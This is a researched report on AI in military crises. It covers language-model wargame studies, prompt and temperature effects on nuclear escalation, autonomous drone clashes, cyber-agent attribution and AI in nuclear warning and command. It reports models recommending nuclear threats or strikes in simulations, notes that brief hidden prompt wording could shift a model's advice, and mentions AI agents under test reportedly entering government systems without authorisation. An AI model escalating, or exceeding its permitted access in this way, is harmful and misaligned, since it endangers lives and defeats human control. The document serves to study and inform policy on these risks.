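A simpler explanation is the rules of the game. A player who is behind on the final turn of a winner-takes-all game will lose by holding back but may win by escalating. Nothing after the final turn counts, whereas a real leader would have to live with the aftermath of a nuclear strike. The deadline games also used scenarios that the open-ended ones did not, including an imminent nuclear attack and the threatened overthrow of a government. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

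Under either explanation, a safety test can mislead if it covers only one kind of game. A tester who had run only the open-ended games would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was a restrained model.

### Nearly 400,000 answers to single questions

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a Washington think tank) and the company Scale AI, had two international-relations experts write 151 scenarios. Seventy-six concern escalation, and the others concern arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country made the decision and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered every prompt five times, giving 380,560 answers.

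Each escalation question offers five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. In one example, Chinese conventional strikes have destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal, strategists see a possible existential threat, and some people advocate a high-yield nuclear strike. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended threatening to use nuclear weapons if the attacks continued.

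The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of escalation answers. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, had the lowest rate, and GLM, from China's Zhipu AI, had the highest. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

The questions have no correct answers, so these percentages are not error rates. A government that had lost half its nuclear arsenal might well threaten nuclear retaliation, and many experts might advise it to. Jensen and colleagues also did not put the questions to human experts, so nobody knows whether 8% or 23% is high.

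Models that were restrained in one area were not reliably restrained in another. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, but it declined to cooperate on arms control in 54% of its answers, more often than five of the other seven models. Each of the eight models recommended against building nuclear weapons at least 99% of the time.

### The same question, a different answer

Models gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. The share ranged from 25% for the Chinese model DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. Some of the differences were minor, such as a conventional threat in one run and conventional force in the next. But for 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

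Suppose a model recommends a nuclear option 20% of the time when asked a particular question. An officer who asks once will probably get a non-nuclear answer and cannot tell from it that the next officer may get a nuclear one. A tester who asks five times still has a 33% chance of never seeing the nuclear answer (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). To bring that chance below 5%, the tester must ask at least 14 times.

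The study's settings account for part of the variation. Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 1, which allows considerable randomness, and shuffled the options each time. The shuffling probably had little effect on escalation, since models picked each of the five positions between 17% and 23% of the time.

The rate of nuclear threats or use varied widely with the country the model advised. Averaged over the models, it was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. GLM reached 55% for North Korea. Some of this may reflect real doctrine, as Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In an earlier benchmark by Jensen and other colleagues, which Elbaum and Panter describe, models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. That benchmark covered older models and foreign policy in general, so the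 two results don't contradict each other, but they show that results from one test are a poor guide to results from another.

Added sentences had smaller effects. Text that described an existential threat and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The rate did not change significantly for the other five models.

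Other researchers have found that models' decisions can change with wording or language even when the crisis stays the same. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Aryan Shrivastava and colleagues in which rewording the prompt of a military simulation changed the models' decisions. They also cite a 2026 paper by R. Touchent, which found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

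### Why the two studies give such different rates

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It chose nuclear use in less than 0.01% of its answers to single questions, but reached Payne's threshold for tactical nuclear use in 64% of its games. The difference must come from the design of the tests.

The two studies' figures differ partly because Jensen and colleagues report a share of answers, while Payne reports a share of games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices in each. If each choice independently carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one use (1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47).

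Payne's results look much less extreme when counted by individual choice. Of the about 600 choices in the tournament that were followed by another turn, he lists 28 at 450 or above, or between 4 and 5%. This count excludes the last turn of every game, when some of the largest jumps occurred.

The scoring matters too. In Payne's game, the side that picks the higher action gains territory in proportion to the gap, and wins outright if its lead is large enough. Full strategic war counts as mutual destruction only if both sides choose it in the same turn. A side that holds back therefore loses territory whenever its opponent does not. The benchmark does not penalize restraint, and models recommended no escalation in 32 to 58% of their answers.

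A live opponent adds to the pressure to escalate. In Payne's games, each player responds to a rival that has been escalating for several turns, and the available actions include intermediate nuclear steps that let both players escalate together in stages. A benchmark question describes a single moment and ends after one answer.

The wording of Payne's scenarios also favours the use of force. In one, success "requires decisive nuclear action", and in another, every option must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation. Wording alone probably explains little of the gap, since the pressure sentences in the benchmark changed no model's results by more than about 8 points, though those sentences were milder than Payne's.

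### Changes that lower escalation

If small changes to a prompt can make a model more aggressive, other changes should be able to make it less so. Elbaum and Panter tested this with Rivera's game on Mistral-7B, a small open model that they expected to be hard to restrain because it had little safety training. They used only the neutral opening and ran ten games for each prompt change.

They also changed the temperature. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a lower temperature makes it choose the most probable words more often. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model has a 70% chance of giving a cautious reply and a 30% chance of giving an aggressive one. At 0.5, the chance of the cautious reply rises to about 84%, and near zero the model gives it almost every time.

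The other changes added fewer than 50 words each to a prompt of about 1,800 words.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh aims against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

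Making the model write out a de-escalation strategy before acting greatly reduced escalation, while telling it about escalation had little effect. Escalation still rose during the games, but the average escalation score on the last day was 6.5 with the de-escalation instruction and 11.1 without it.

No country took nuclear action under that instruction. The unmodified games had averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per country per game, or about six in total across eight countries and ten games. If most of those six came from one or two games that escalated sharply, their absence from the ten games with the instruction could be partly luck.

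Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that some of the escalation in earlier studies came from default settings that a user can change for free. But the results come from a single small model, and the game did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so an adviser that always recommended giving way would have scored very well. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2's restraint led opponents to escalate against it, and it lost.

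Lowering the temperature is safe only if the model's most likely answer is the cautious one. If the probabilities in the example were reversed, the same low temperature would make the aggressive reply nearly certain. In the benchmark, Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

If adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt can cut a model's escalation by more than half, other wording might increase it. The commander who reads the model's advice may never see the prompt that shaped it.

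### From simulated crises to real ones

No state is known to have handed launch decisions to a language model. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of such decisions, and Payne notes that nobody proposes otherwise. In his games the model's choice takes effect at once, whereas a real recommendation would go to a person who could reject it, although automation bias weakens that check.

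The more realistic concern is the advice language models give in ordinary military planning, where they are already used. According to Computer Weekly, most parts of the US military use Claude together with the Maven targeting system every day. Claude's advice there may not resemble its moves in Payne's games, because a military version runs with its own instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system separately.

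The tested models are also out of date, since their developers have released newer ones. The studies don't show whether models are becoming more or less aggressive over time, because each used different rules. Rerunning Payne's 21 games with current models would help, although he warns that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all of his findings.

Another objection is that escalating may simply have been a good way to win the game. The countries were fictional, the models were scored on territory, and many games had a deadline. The models' training data also include a large body of Cold War writing on nuclear strategy. No people played under the same rules, so it is unclear whether human players would have been more careful.

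Payne replies that the Cold War framing cannot explain everything, because the three models behaved very differently when given identical instructions. This is a fair answer to the claim that the scenario dictated the outcome, but it does not show that any of the models would behave the same way outside a game.

The evidence that models give inconsistent advice is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on the simulation having a score, a deadline or an opponent. A model that recommends a nuclear threat one day and restraint the next, given the same facts, is a poor adviser whichever answer is right. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness in the model's output, close to zero would make repeated answers to the same prompt match. But two officers who described the same crisis in different words could still get different advice without knowing it.

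A planning staff can partly protect itself from unreliable advice by asking a model the same question many times, varying the wording and the order of the options. If the answers vary, the staff knows not to rely on any one of them. Consistent answers show that the advice is stable, though the model may be making the same mistake every time.

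## Autonomous weapons, cyber agents and the speed of fighting

Military planners who distrust a language model's advice have time to ask again, but a ship's gun has only seconds to hit an incoming missile, so its designers decide in advance what it will shoot at. Dozens of navies have used such guns for years, and a 2017 survey cited by Maas and colleagues counted 49 deployed weapon systems that could engage targets without a human operator. The older systems mostly work in narrow settings such as the open sea. A newer worry is how two sides' autonomous weapons will interact when they meet.

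### Why each side automates

A commander who takes 30 seconds to confirm each shot is at no disadvantage against an equally careful opponent, but an opponent whose drones fire without confirmation will usually hit first. Both sides therefore have a reason to drop the check. If both do, they lose the safeguard and neither gains a speed advantage.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) reports that Chinese scholars call the end point of this process a battlefield "singularity", while some Americans call it "hyperwar". Both terms mean fighting too fast for people to control. Leaders could then struggle to limit or end the war, even if handing decisions to machines had seemed necessary. Diplomacy also suffers, because rival governments have no time to talk during a clash that lasts three minutes.

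One compromise is to keep a human "on the loop", meaning the weapon acts by itself but a supervisor can stop it. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper that urges legislation, argues that this supervision collapses under realistic conditions because of automation bias and short decision times. A supervisor with ten seconds to review 20 drones, for example, has half a second for each.

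In Ukraine, jamming has been a more immediate reason to automate than speed. Both armies jam radio signals so heavily that many remotely controlled drones never reach their targets, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. A drone that needs no radio link avoids this problem, so armies would want autonomy even if they didn't fear being slower than their enemies.

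### A clash between two drone fleets

Two hypothetical rivals, North and South, patrol a disputed strait with armed drones. North's drones may fire at any aircraft that approaches them with its targeting radar on. South's drones must approach any unidentified aircraft within 10 km and examine it with their own targeting radar. Each side has tested its rule and found it sensible.

1. **0 seconds:** A navigation error takes a northern drone off its route and within 10 km of a southern one.
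2. **5 seconds:** The southern drone turns towards it and switches on its targeting radar.
3. **10 seconds:** The northern drone's software classifies the approach as an attack and launches a missile.
4. **20 seconds:** The missile destroys the southern drone. South's network marks all northern drones nearby as hostile, and the southern drones open fire.
5. **60 seconds:** North's software locates the ship that controls the southern drones. A shore battery on automatic settings fires at it.
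6. **3 minutes:** The ship is burning and sailors are dead. Officers in both capitals receive their first full reports.

North's records accurately show a radar lock before its first shot, and South's accurately show an intruder that fired first. An accident started the chain of events, but most of the escalation was inadvertent, because each side had deliberately chosen a rule without foreseeing how the other side's weapons would respond.

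Ordinary testing would probably have missed this. To find it, North would have needed to know South's rules, which South keeps secret and can change. The American uncrewed fighter YFQ-44A has already switched between two companies' autonomy programs during a flight, Hindustan Times reports, so a software update can change a drone's tactics. The number of combinations is also large. If each side's drones have 20 possible responses, one exchange has 400 combinations and a sequence of three has 64 million.

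The most useful point to interrupt the chain is before the shore battery fires, when the clash has destroyed only machines. Requiring a human order to attack a crewed ship would put North at little disadvantage, since a ship can't go far in the few minutes an officer needs to decide.

### The flash-crash analogy

People who fear a "flash war" have in mind the American stock-market crash of 6 May 2010. According to a joint report by two American regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, an investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The program matched its sales to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster even though few new buyers had arrived. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was nearly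 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. Other researchers dispute how much of the fall this program caused.

The Chicago exchange's software stopped the fall in the futures by automatically halting trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes, a few of them to one cent. That evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

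War has no equivalent of a trading halt. An exchange can stop trading because every order passes through its computers and every trader has accepted its rules. Nobody can stop two hostile fleets at once, and a state that pauses its own drones can't be sure that its rival will do the same. An exchange can also cancel trades afterward, but the sinking of a ship can't be undone. Hotlines and agreements on handling incidents are the nearest substitutes, but they depend on people having time to talk.

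The analogy also exaggerates the danger, because a trading program can send orders for as long as the market is open, whereas drones run out of missiles and fuel. The imagined clash in the strait would have ended within minutes if North had not connected a shore battery to the same automatic system. The risk of war therefore depends heavily on how many other weapons an automated clash can set off, though no war is known to have started this way.

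### What happened when people played

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND studied conventional crises for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), partly by running a wargame with AI and autonomous systems. Players signaled resolve by choosing how much autonomy to give their forces. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Wong and colleagues also expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

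A player can signal commitment by taking humans out of the decision, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel, but this also removes a chance to correct a mistake. RAND calls the report exploratory and recommends wargames with additional scenarios. One game can show that such escalation is possible but not how likely it is.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, says in an interview with the institution that a wargame needs human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. Simulations in which language models play each other are not wargames by that definition. According to the Hoover Institution, her Maritime Crisis Wargame brought together people from national security, foreign policy, technology and business to explore how new technologies and conventional forces affect nuclear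 stability. It belongs to a series that compares how people in different countries respond to a crisis.

Schneider also worked with Trinkunas, Max Lamparth and others on *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which used a US–China game to compare experts with language models. The 107 experts played in teams that advised the American president over two moves, with options from diplomacy to invasion. In the first move, they also set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly gave each team one of four descriptions of the weapon to test whether the description changed the team's decisions. They found considerable agreement between the experts and the language models.

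*How AI could make wars go nuclear* includes an account by a player on the Chinese side of what is apparently another of Schneider's games. The team had an AI system that could choose a response faster than any human. It had reached 95% accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. The players required a human to give the final order before it fired, which the narrator says turned out to be "not cautious enough".

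CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* found less cause for alarm. In games that CSIS ran as a randomised trial in early 2023, the level of AI had no observable effect on players' strategies. This is compatible with RAND's result, because people may pursue the same strategy with or without AI and still be surprised by how quickly their weapons act.

None of these games can give a reliable rate of escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) point out that researchers usually run a wargame only a few times and cannot control every variable, and that the games attract players inclined to act. Even 107 players are a small sample once they form teams. With five people per team, for example, each of the four weapon descriptions would have had only about five teams.

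### What autonomous weapons do now

In the drone war in Ukraine, a person usually still chooses the target. The operator marks it on a screen, and software steers the drone for the last few seconds, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. Hindustan Times reports that Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since the start of the year. The ministry also said that a human decides whether to use the technology.

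Claims that a weapon has chosen its own target are harder to verify. According to Maas and colleagues, a 2021 UN report suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had autonomously attacked soldiers fleeing a battle in Libya. They also say it is difficult to tell whether drones capable of full autonomy have operated that way in Ukraine.

The best-documented case came on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Operators had sent a group of about six drones towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line. Onboard software apparently selected the final target, probably the station's propane tanks. The drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there.

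The widely repeated claim that a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainians was fully autonomous comes from a single *New York Times* investigation published on 24 August. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* give shorter accounts, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes the evidence in more detail.

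| Evidence | Who supports it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had no antennas and sent no radio signals | Ukrainian investigators and officials | Nobody was steering them remotely |
| Wrecks of two similar drones contained Nvidia minicomputers | Reporters photographed them, and Nvidia identified the part | The drones could run image-recognition software |
| Code listed the kinds of target the system should attack | Ukrainian experts who read an unencrypted module | The software could choose a target |

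Only the code directly supports the claim that the software could choose a target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates would also need no antenna, and the minicomputer could be used only for navigation. The code is known through experts on one side of the war, and Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the *New York Times* article. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with autonomous targeting. The claim is therefore credible, but no neutral examination of the evidence has confirmed it.

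People programmed the drones and sent them to a particular petrol station, so War on the Rocks (2026) goes too far in describing the weapon as having "no human involvement". The incident also doesn't show software choosing to kill civilians, because the drone failed to reach the target it had apparently selected. The more basic failure was that a cheap machine carrying explosives flew into a city and couldn't get around a building.

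### Are drone swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Some campaigners for limits on autonomous weapons argue that swarms of small armed drones could kill on the scale of weapons of mass destruction. Anthony Aguirre's estimate of 40 million dollars for an attack with 100,000 casualties assumed that one drone costs 100 dollars. That unit price now looks too low. According to Hindustan Times, the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law sells a targeting module from 150 dollars and says it adds 10 to 20% to a drone's cost. That implies a total of about 900 to 1,650 dollars per drone.

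If Aguirre's other assumptions hold, the same attack would cost 360 to 660 million dollars, and one causing a million casualties would cost 3.6 to 6.6 billion. Large states could afford that, but few terrorist groups could. Simpler drones built only to attack people at short range might cost less.

Range limits the threat more than price does. Maas and colleagues doubt that insect-sized drones could do much beyond reconnaissance, because they can carry so little power and weight. Larger drones still need a launch site fairly close to their victims. Transporting them there is feasible, since 200,000 drones would fit into about 60 large shipping containers if each took up 20 litres when packed. But the attacker must then open the containers near a city and launch the drones without anyone intervening.

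Jamming a drone's radio link is a common defence, but it does not work against autonomous drones that operate without one. Guns, nets and interceptor drones can still stop some of them, and people can shelter behind closed doors once the first wave has revealed the attack. Aguirre's assumption that half of the drones succeed may therefore be far too high for a large attack, though defenders could run out of ammunition. In 2020, the US Navy was already discussing tactics for swarms of up to a million drones.

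Maas and colleagues cite the researcher Zachary Kallenborn, who thinks that drone swarms could kill and destroy as much as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but not as much as most major nuclear weapons. If he is right, a large swarm could reasonably count as a weapon of mass destruction, though it would take many attacks on that scale to kill a million people across several regions. Drones could also spread chemical or biological agents, in which case the number of deaths would depend mainly on the agent.

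### When nobody knows who sent a cyber agent

Radar can usually trace where a missile came from. When an AI agent breaks into a computer network, investigators must use the server addresses, fragments of code and pattern of behaviour it leaves behind to work out whether a government ordered the intrusion, criminals did it for money, or a company's agent exceeded its instructions.

Early evidence may not show whether a government ordered a cyber intrusion. Suppose an AI agent running on servers in a rival country enters a power company's network during a crisis. The traffic would look the same whether the rival's intelligence service or a private laboratory had started the agent. Because the traffic fits both explanations equally well, it should not change anyone's mind about which is true, but officials who already suspect an attack will still feel that it confirms their suspicion.

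A rival government's honest denial of a cyber intrusion may not help, because that government may not know what a company on its territory has done, and the company may find out days later. According to War on the Rocks, AI agents under test reportedly entered government systems without authorisation in 2026, so an intrusion that no state ordered is realistic. A third party could also exploit the confusion by making its own attack look like the rival's, which would be catalytic escalation.

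States have so far answered most serious cyber intrusions with sanctions, criminal charges or intrusions of their own, so blaming the wrong state for one would probably not start a war by itself. The danger is greater if the intrusion disrupts military networks while forces are already on alert, because a government may then interpret it as preparation for an attack and feel unable to wait for forensic evidence of who was responsible.

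### Losing machines instead of people

Uncrewed weapons might also make escalation less likely. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment. He said killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If a pilot had died, Trump would have found it much harder to hold back.

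States may take more risks with uncrewed systems than with crewed ones. A government can send a drone where it would not send a pilot, and its rival may be more willing to shoot the drone down. Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* notes that uncrewed vessels let a navy project power into contested areas without endangering more sailors, but warns that autonomous weapons also create new ways for conflicts to escalate unintentionally. In RAND's wargame, crewed forces seemed better than uncrewed ones at deterring an opponent.

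Uncrewed patrols lower the overall risk only if the drop in each incident's chance of escalating outweighs the rise in the number of incidents. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to know whether it does. The benefit also shrinks once automated weapons can fire on crewed ships or bases, because the first loss of a machine may then lead to human deaths before any leader can show restraint.

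## How AI could make nuclear forces less stable

A nuclear-armed state has the least reason to strike first when it trusts its warning system and expects enough of its weapons to survive an attack. AI could weaken both kinds of confidence. A government could also be tempted to use AI to automate retaliation, which would make its nuclear threats more believable but its mistakes harder to stop.

### From sensor to leader

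A warning of nuclear attack passes through several hands before it reaches someone who can order a response. In the United States the chain looks roughly like this:

| Step | What happens now | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Infrared satellites and radars pick up a launch | Software that filters out objects that are not missiles |
| Assessment | Operators judge whether the launch is real and threatening | A combined reading of sensor data, past launches and intelligence on enemy readiness |
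| Advice | Officers brief the president, who has a printed handbook of options | A searchable display, or a program that recommends an option |
| Orders | Launch messages go out to nuclear forces by landline and radio | Software that finds a working route after an attack, or reassigns targets when a missile fails |

Austin Long, who used to work on strategic stability for the American Joint Staff, goes through these steps in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). In his expert judgement, AI in detection and assessment will add only a modest risk of false alarms, because software already does much of the infrared and radar data processing.

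Long is more cautious about advice to the president. Putting the printed handbook on a tablet might change little, but the tablet could then link to databases, predict what the president is trying to ask, and eventually recommend a course of action with its pros and cons. Because each addition is small, a government could end up with an AI adviser without ever deciding to adopt one.

Experts disagree about how much AI is already used in nuclear command. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, September 2025) reported no evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into these systems. Participants in a February 2026 meeting held by the Federation of American Scientists said that some components already contained it. Part of the disagreement may be about which systems count as part of nuclear command. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command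 systems, and many other systems feed them information. Shanahan worries most about these other systems, because a president may read an intelligence report without knowing that AI shaped it.

### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, a recording of a simulated missile attack went out by mistake from the headquarters of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command. Air-defence aircraft took off in response. According to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, which draws on an American diplomatic account from the time, built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes. The aircraft carried no nuclear weapons, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert level.

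AI could have helped by comparing the reported attack with live satellite and radar data, which showed no missiles, but this would have saved a few minutes at most because the existing checks found the error quickly. An AI system that received only the exercise recording could have made things worse by mistaking the simulated attack for a real one, since exercise writers try to make attacks look real.

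A modern chatbot summarising a report could also leave out that it describes an exercise. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical case in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional strike, another turns the summary into a briefing, and a third uses the briefing as background for an urgent recommendation. An officer would then see three reports that agree only because they all come from the same fictional strike.

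When the Soviet satellite warning system raised a false alarm on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov attributed it to a computer error and did not pass it on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that if he had, Soviet leaders might have ordered immediate retaliation.

AI might have caught the fault before the alarm reached Petrov. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that looks for unusual sensor readings to tell a malfunction from a launch. But if the false signal had passed that check, Petrov would have had two systems indicating an attack, and automation bias might have led him to believe them. He may have found it easier to dismiss the alarm because he did not fully trust the system. Still, another officer might have reported an attack, so relying on the judgment of whoever is on duty is a weak safeguard.

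A different Soviet program, VRYAN, did add to the danger that year. It estimated the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz's 2025 preprint *Out of the Loop*, Soviet officials fed it mostly data that confirmed their existing belief in American aggression. This was enough to bias its output without any malfunction, and the biased output contributed to a scare in which Soviet forces went to higher readiness during Able Archer, a NATO exercise.

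### Why real attacks supply almost no training data

Warning systems have plenty of data on missile launches because states often test missiles, but they have no data on large nuclear missile attacks, which have never happened. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* treats this lack of attack data as a major obstacle to trusting AI with nuclear decisions.

A program trained only on peaceful launches could score perfectly by calling every launch harmless. To teach it what an attack looks like, its designers would have to invent examples. The program would then learn what exercise writers think an attack looks like, so it might mistake the 1979 recording of a simulated attack for a real one.

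Peaceful launches can at least show how often a program raises false alarms, but only after a great many of them. Suppose the program correctly dismisses 1,000 harmless launches in a row. Its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because a program with that rate would pass the same test about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At a 0.3% rate, 200 launches a year would produce a false alarm about every 20 months.

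No number of peaceful launches can show whether the program would recognise a real attack, especially if the attacker had found a way to manipulate its data. The hardest part is judging whether a correctly detected launch is a threat. Agahi points out that this depends on the political and military situation, which AI may not know.

### Perimeter and the wish to automate

During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, to make sure it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how it worked:

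1. Someone switched it on.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors looked for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they found one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link was dead, the system passed launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker.

Perimeter was only partly automatic because an officer still had to act. It also required an explosion, so a false missile warning like the one in 1983 alone would not have triggered it. Some form of the system may still be active.

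A state is most likely to want such a system if it fears a first strike that kills its leaders and cuts their communications. Other states have dealt with this fear by letting commanders launch under certain conditions or by making it clear who takes over if the leader dies. Long notes that the United States has done both. Soviet leaders had no clear line of succession and did not trust their officers enough, so they relied on a machine instead. An autocrat today could want one for the same reasons.

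This kind of automation could make a crisis safer. A leader who is certain that retaliation will follow an attack can wait for an ambiguous warning to clear up instead of launching on it. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American system on similar grounds, arguing that faster and stealthier weapons leave too little time to respond. But if the sensors and the communications link failed together, an officer in a bunker might receive the authority to launch when no attack had taken place.

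### Are automated threats more believable?

A state could also use automation to help it seize territory. If Russia invaded Estonia and threatened nuclear war against anyone who intervened, other governments might not believe the threat, because carrying it out would invite nuclear retaliation. Automating the launch might make the threat more convincing, because a computer would not factor in the risk of retaliation unless someone programmed it to.

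Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on two samples of the British public and on 117 members of parliament. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version people kept control of the launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO carried out such an attack, and said whether Britain should take part.

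| Sample | Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Did it make people less willing to cross the line? | Did it make an accidental launch seem more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes: 20% were strongly opposed, compared with 10.9% | Yes, by over 13 points |
| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Yes | Not significantly | Yes |
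| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No: about 39% in both versions | Yes: support was about 9 points lower | No |

The wording explains some of the difference between the two public samples. The first group read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers dropped that sentence for the second group because someone might be able to override a real system.

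Oddly, automation made members of parliament more willing to back down without making them think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have expected voters to forgive a retreat from such an unusual threat. The effect is small in absolute terms, since 9% of 117 is about ten people. Each politician read both versions, which made the comparison more precise but also showed them what the researchers were comparing.

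An explicit threat has much of this effect without automation. In Schwartz and Horowitz's preprint, 54% of the first public sample supported crossing the line when Putin's warning was vague and did not mention nuclear weapons. Support averaged 45% across the two versions in which he made an explicit nuclear threat.

In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz restated their findings for a wider audience in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. They report an effect of over 13 points on the public's belief in the threat, slightly more than the 12.3 points in the first sample. The figure seems to come from the second sample, because they refer to more than 1,000 citizens. They call the effects "meaningful but modest" and think most leaders are unlikely to automate a launch.

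Schwartz and Horowitz also discuss bluffing. A state that benefits from having an automated system also benefits from pretending to have one, and it won't show its code to an enemy who might find a weakness in it. In their experiments, they avoided this problem by telling participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the Russian order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. In a real crisis, governments would have to decide whether to believe the claim. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a government could consider backing down even if it only partly believed the claim.

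The system in the experiment would be much more dangerous than Perimeter. It would launch when software detected a NATO missile or a deployment of strike aircraft, both of which are easier to misidentify than a nuclear explosion. A misread radar track over Estonia could start a nuclear war. The risk of an accident also helps make the threat work, so a government that wanted the leverage would have a reason not to make its system too safe.

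### Finding mobile missiles and submarines

Missile launchers on trucks, like submarines, survive because an enemy does not know where they are. AI could help an attacker find them by searching images and sensor data faster than people can.

Reading satellite images quickly matters a great deal because the area in which a mobile launcher could be grows with the square of the time since it was photographed. A launcher that can drive at 40 km/h in any direction could be anywhere within 20 km after thirty minutes, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If software reads the image and a missile arrives within six minutes, the area is only about 50 square kilometres.

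According to Long, American analysts already use machine learning to sort satellite images because there are too many for people to handle alone. But sorting images faster does not help find a missile launcher if no satellite was overhead or the launcher was in a tunnel. The other side can also build decoys, which may fool an image classifier more easily than an experienced analyst.

Submarines are harder to detect. Software would have to pick out a faint signal from the noise of the ocean, and it can only find signals that sensors have recorded. Shanahan writes that reliable detection of submarines would be especially destabilising, but does not claim that any state has achieved it. SIPRI expects the most important retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states to remain survivable in the near term.

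### An example with four submarines

Suppose a state has four submarines at sea and an attacker has a 50% chance of finding and destroying each one. If the four outcomes are independent, the attacker has about a 6% chance of destroying all four (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). If better surveillance raises the chance for each submarine to 90%, the chance of destroying all four rises to about 66% (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The state is then more than ten times as likely to lose its whole force, although the chance of losing each submarine has less than doubled.

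The four chances may not be independent. If all the submarines make the same noise or use the same radio procedure, a method that finds one may find them all. If the attacker has a 50% chance of discovering a method that finds all four, and can find none without it, each submarine still has a 50% chance of being lost, but the chance of losing all four rises from 6% to 50%.

Other links between the submarines make the attack harder. If one submarine is destroyed, the crews of the others may learn of it and hide better or prepare to launch. The attacker would therefore need to strike all four at nearly the same time, which means keeping track of the first one found while looking for the last.

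The calculation also assumes that all four submarines are at sea, but a submarine in port is easy to find. If only one of the four is on patrol, the chance of losing the whole force may be close to the chance of losing that one submarine, which is 90% in the worse case.

### Why fear is enough

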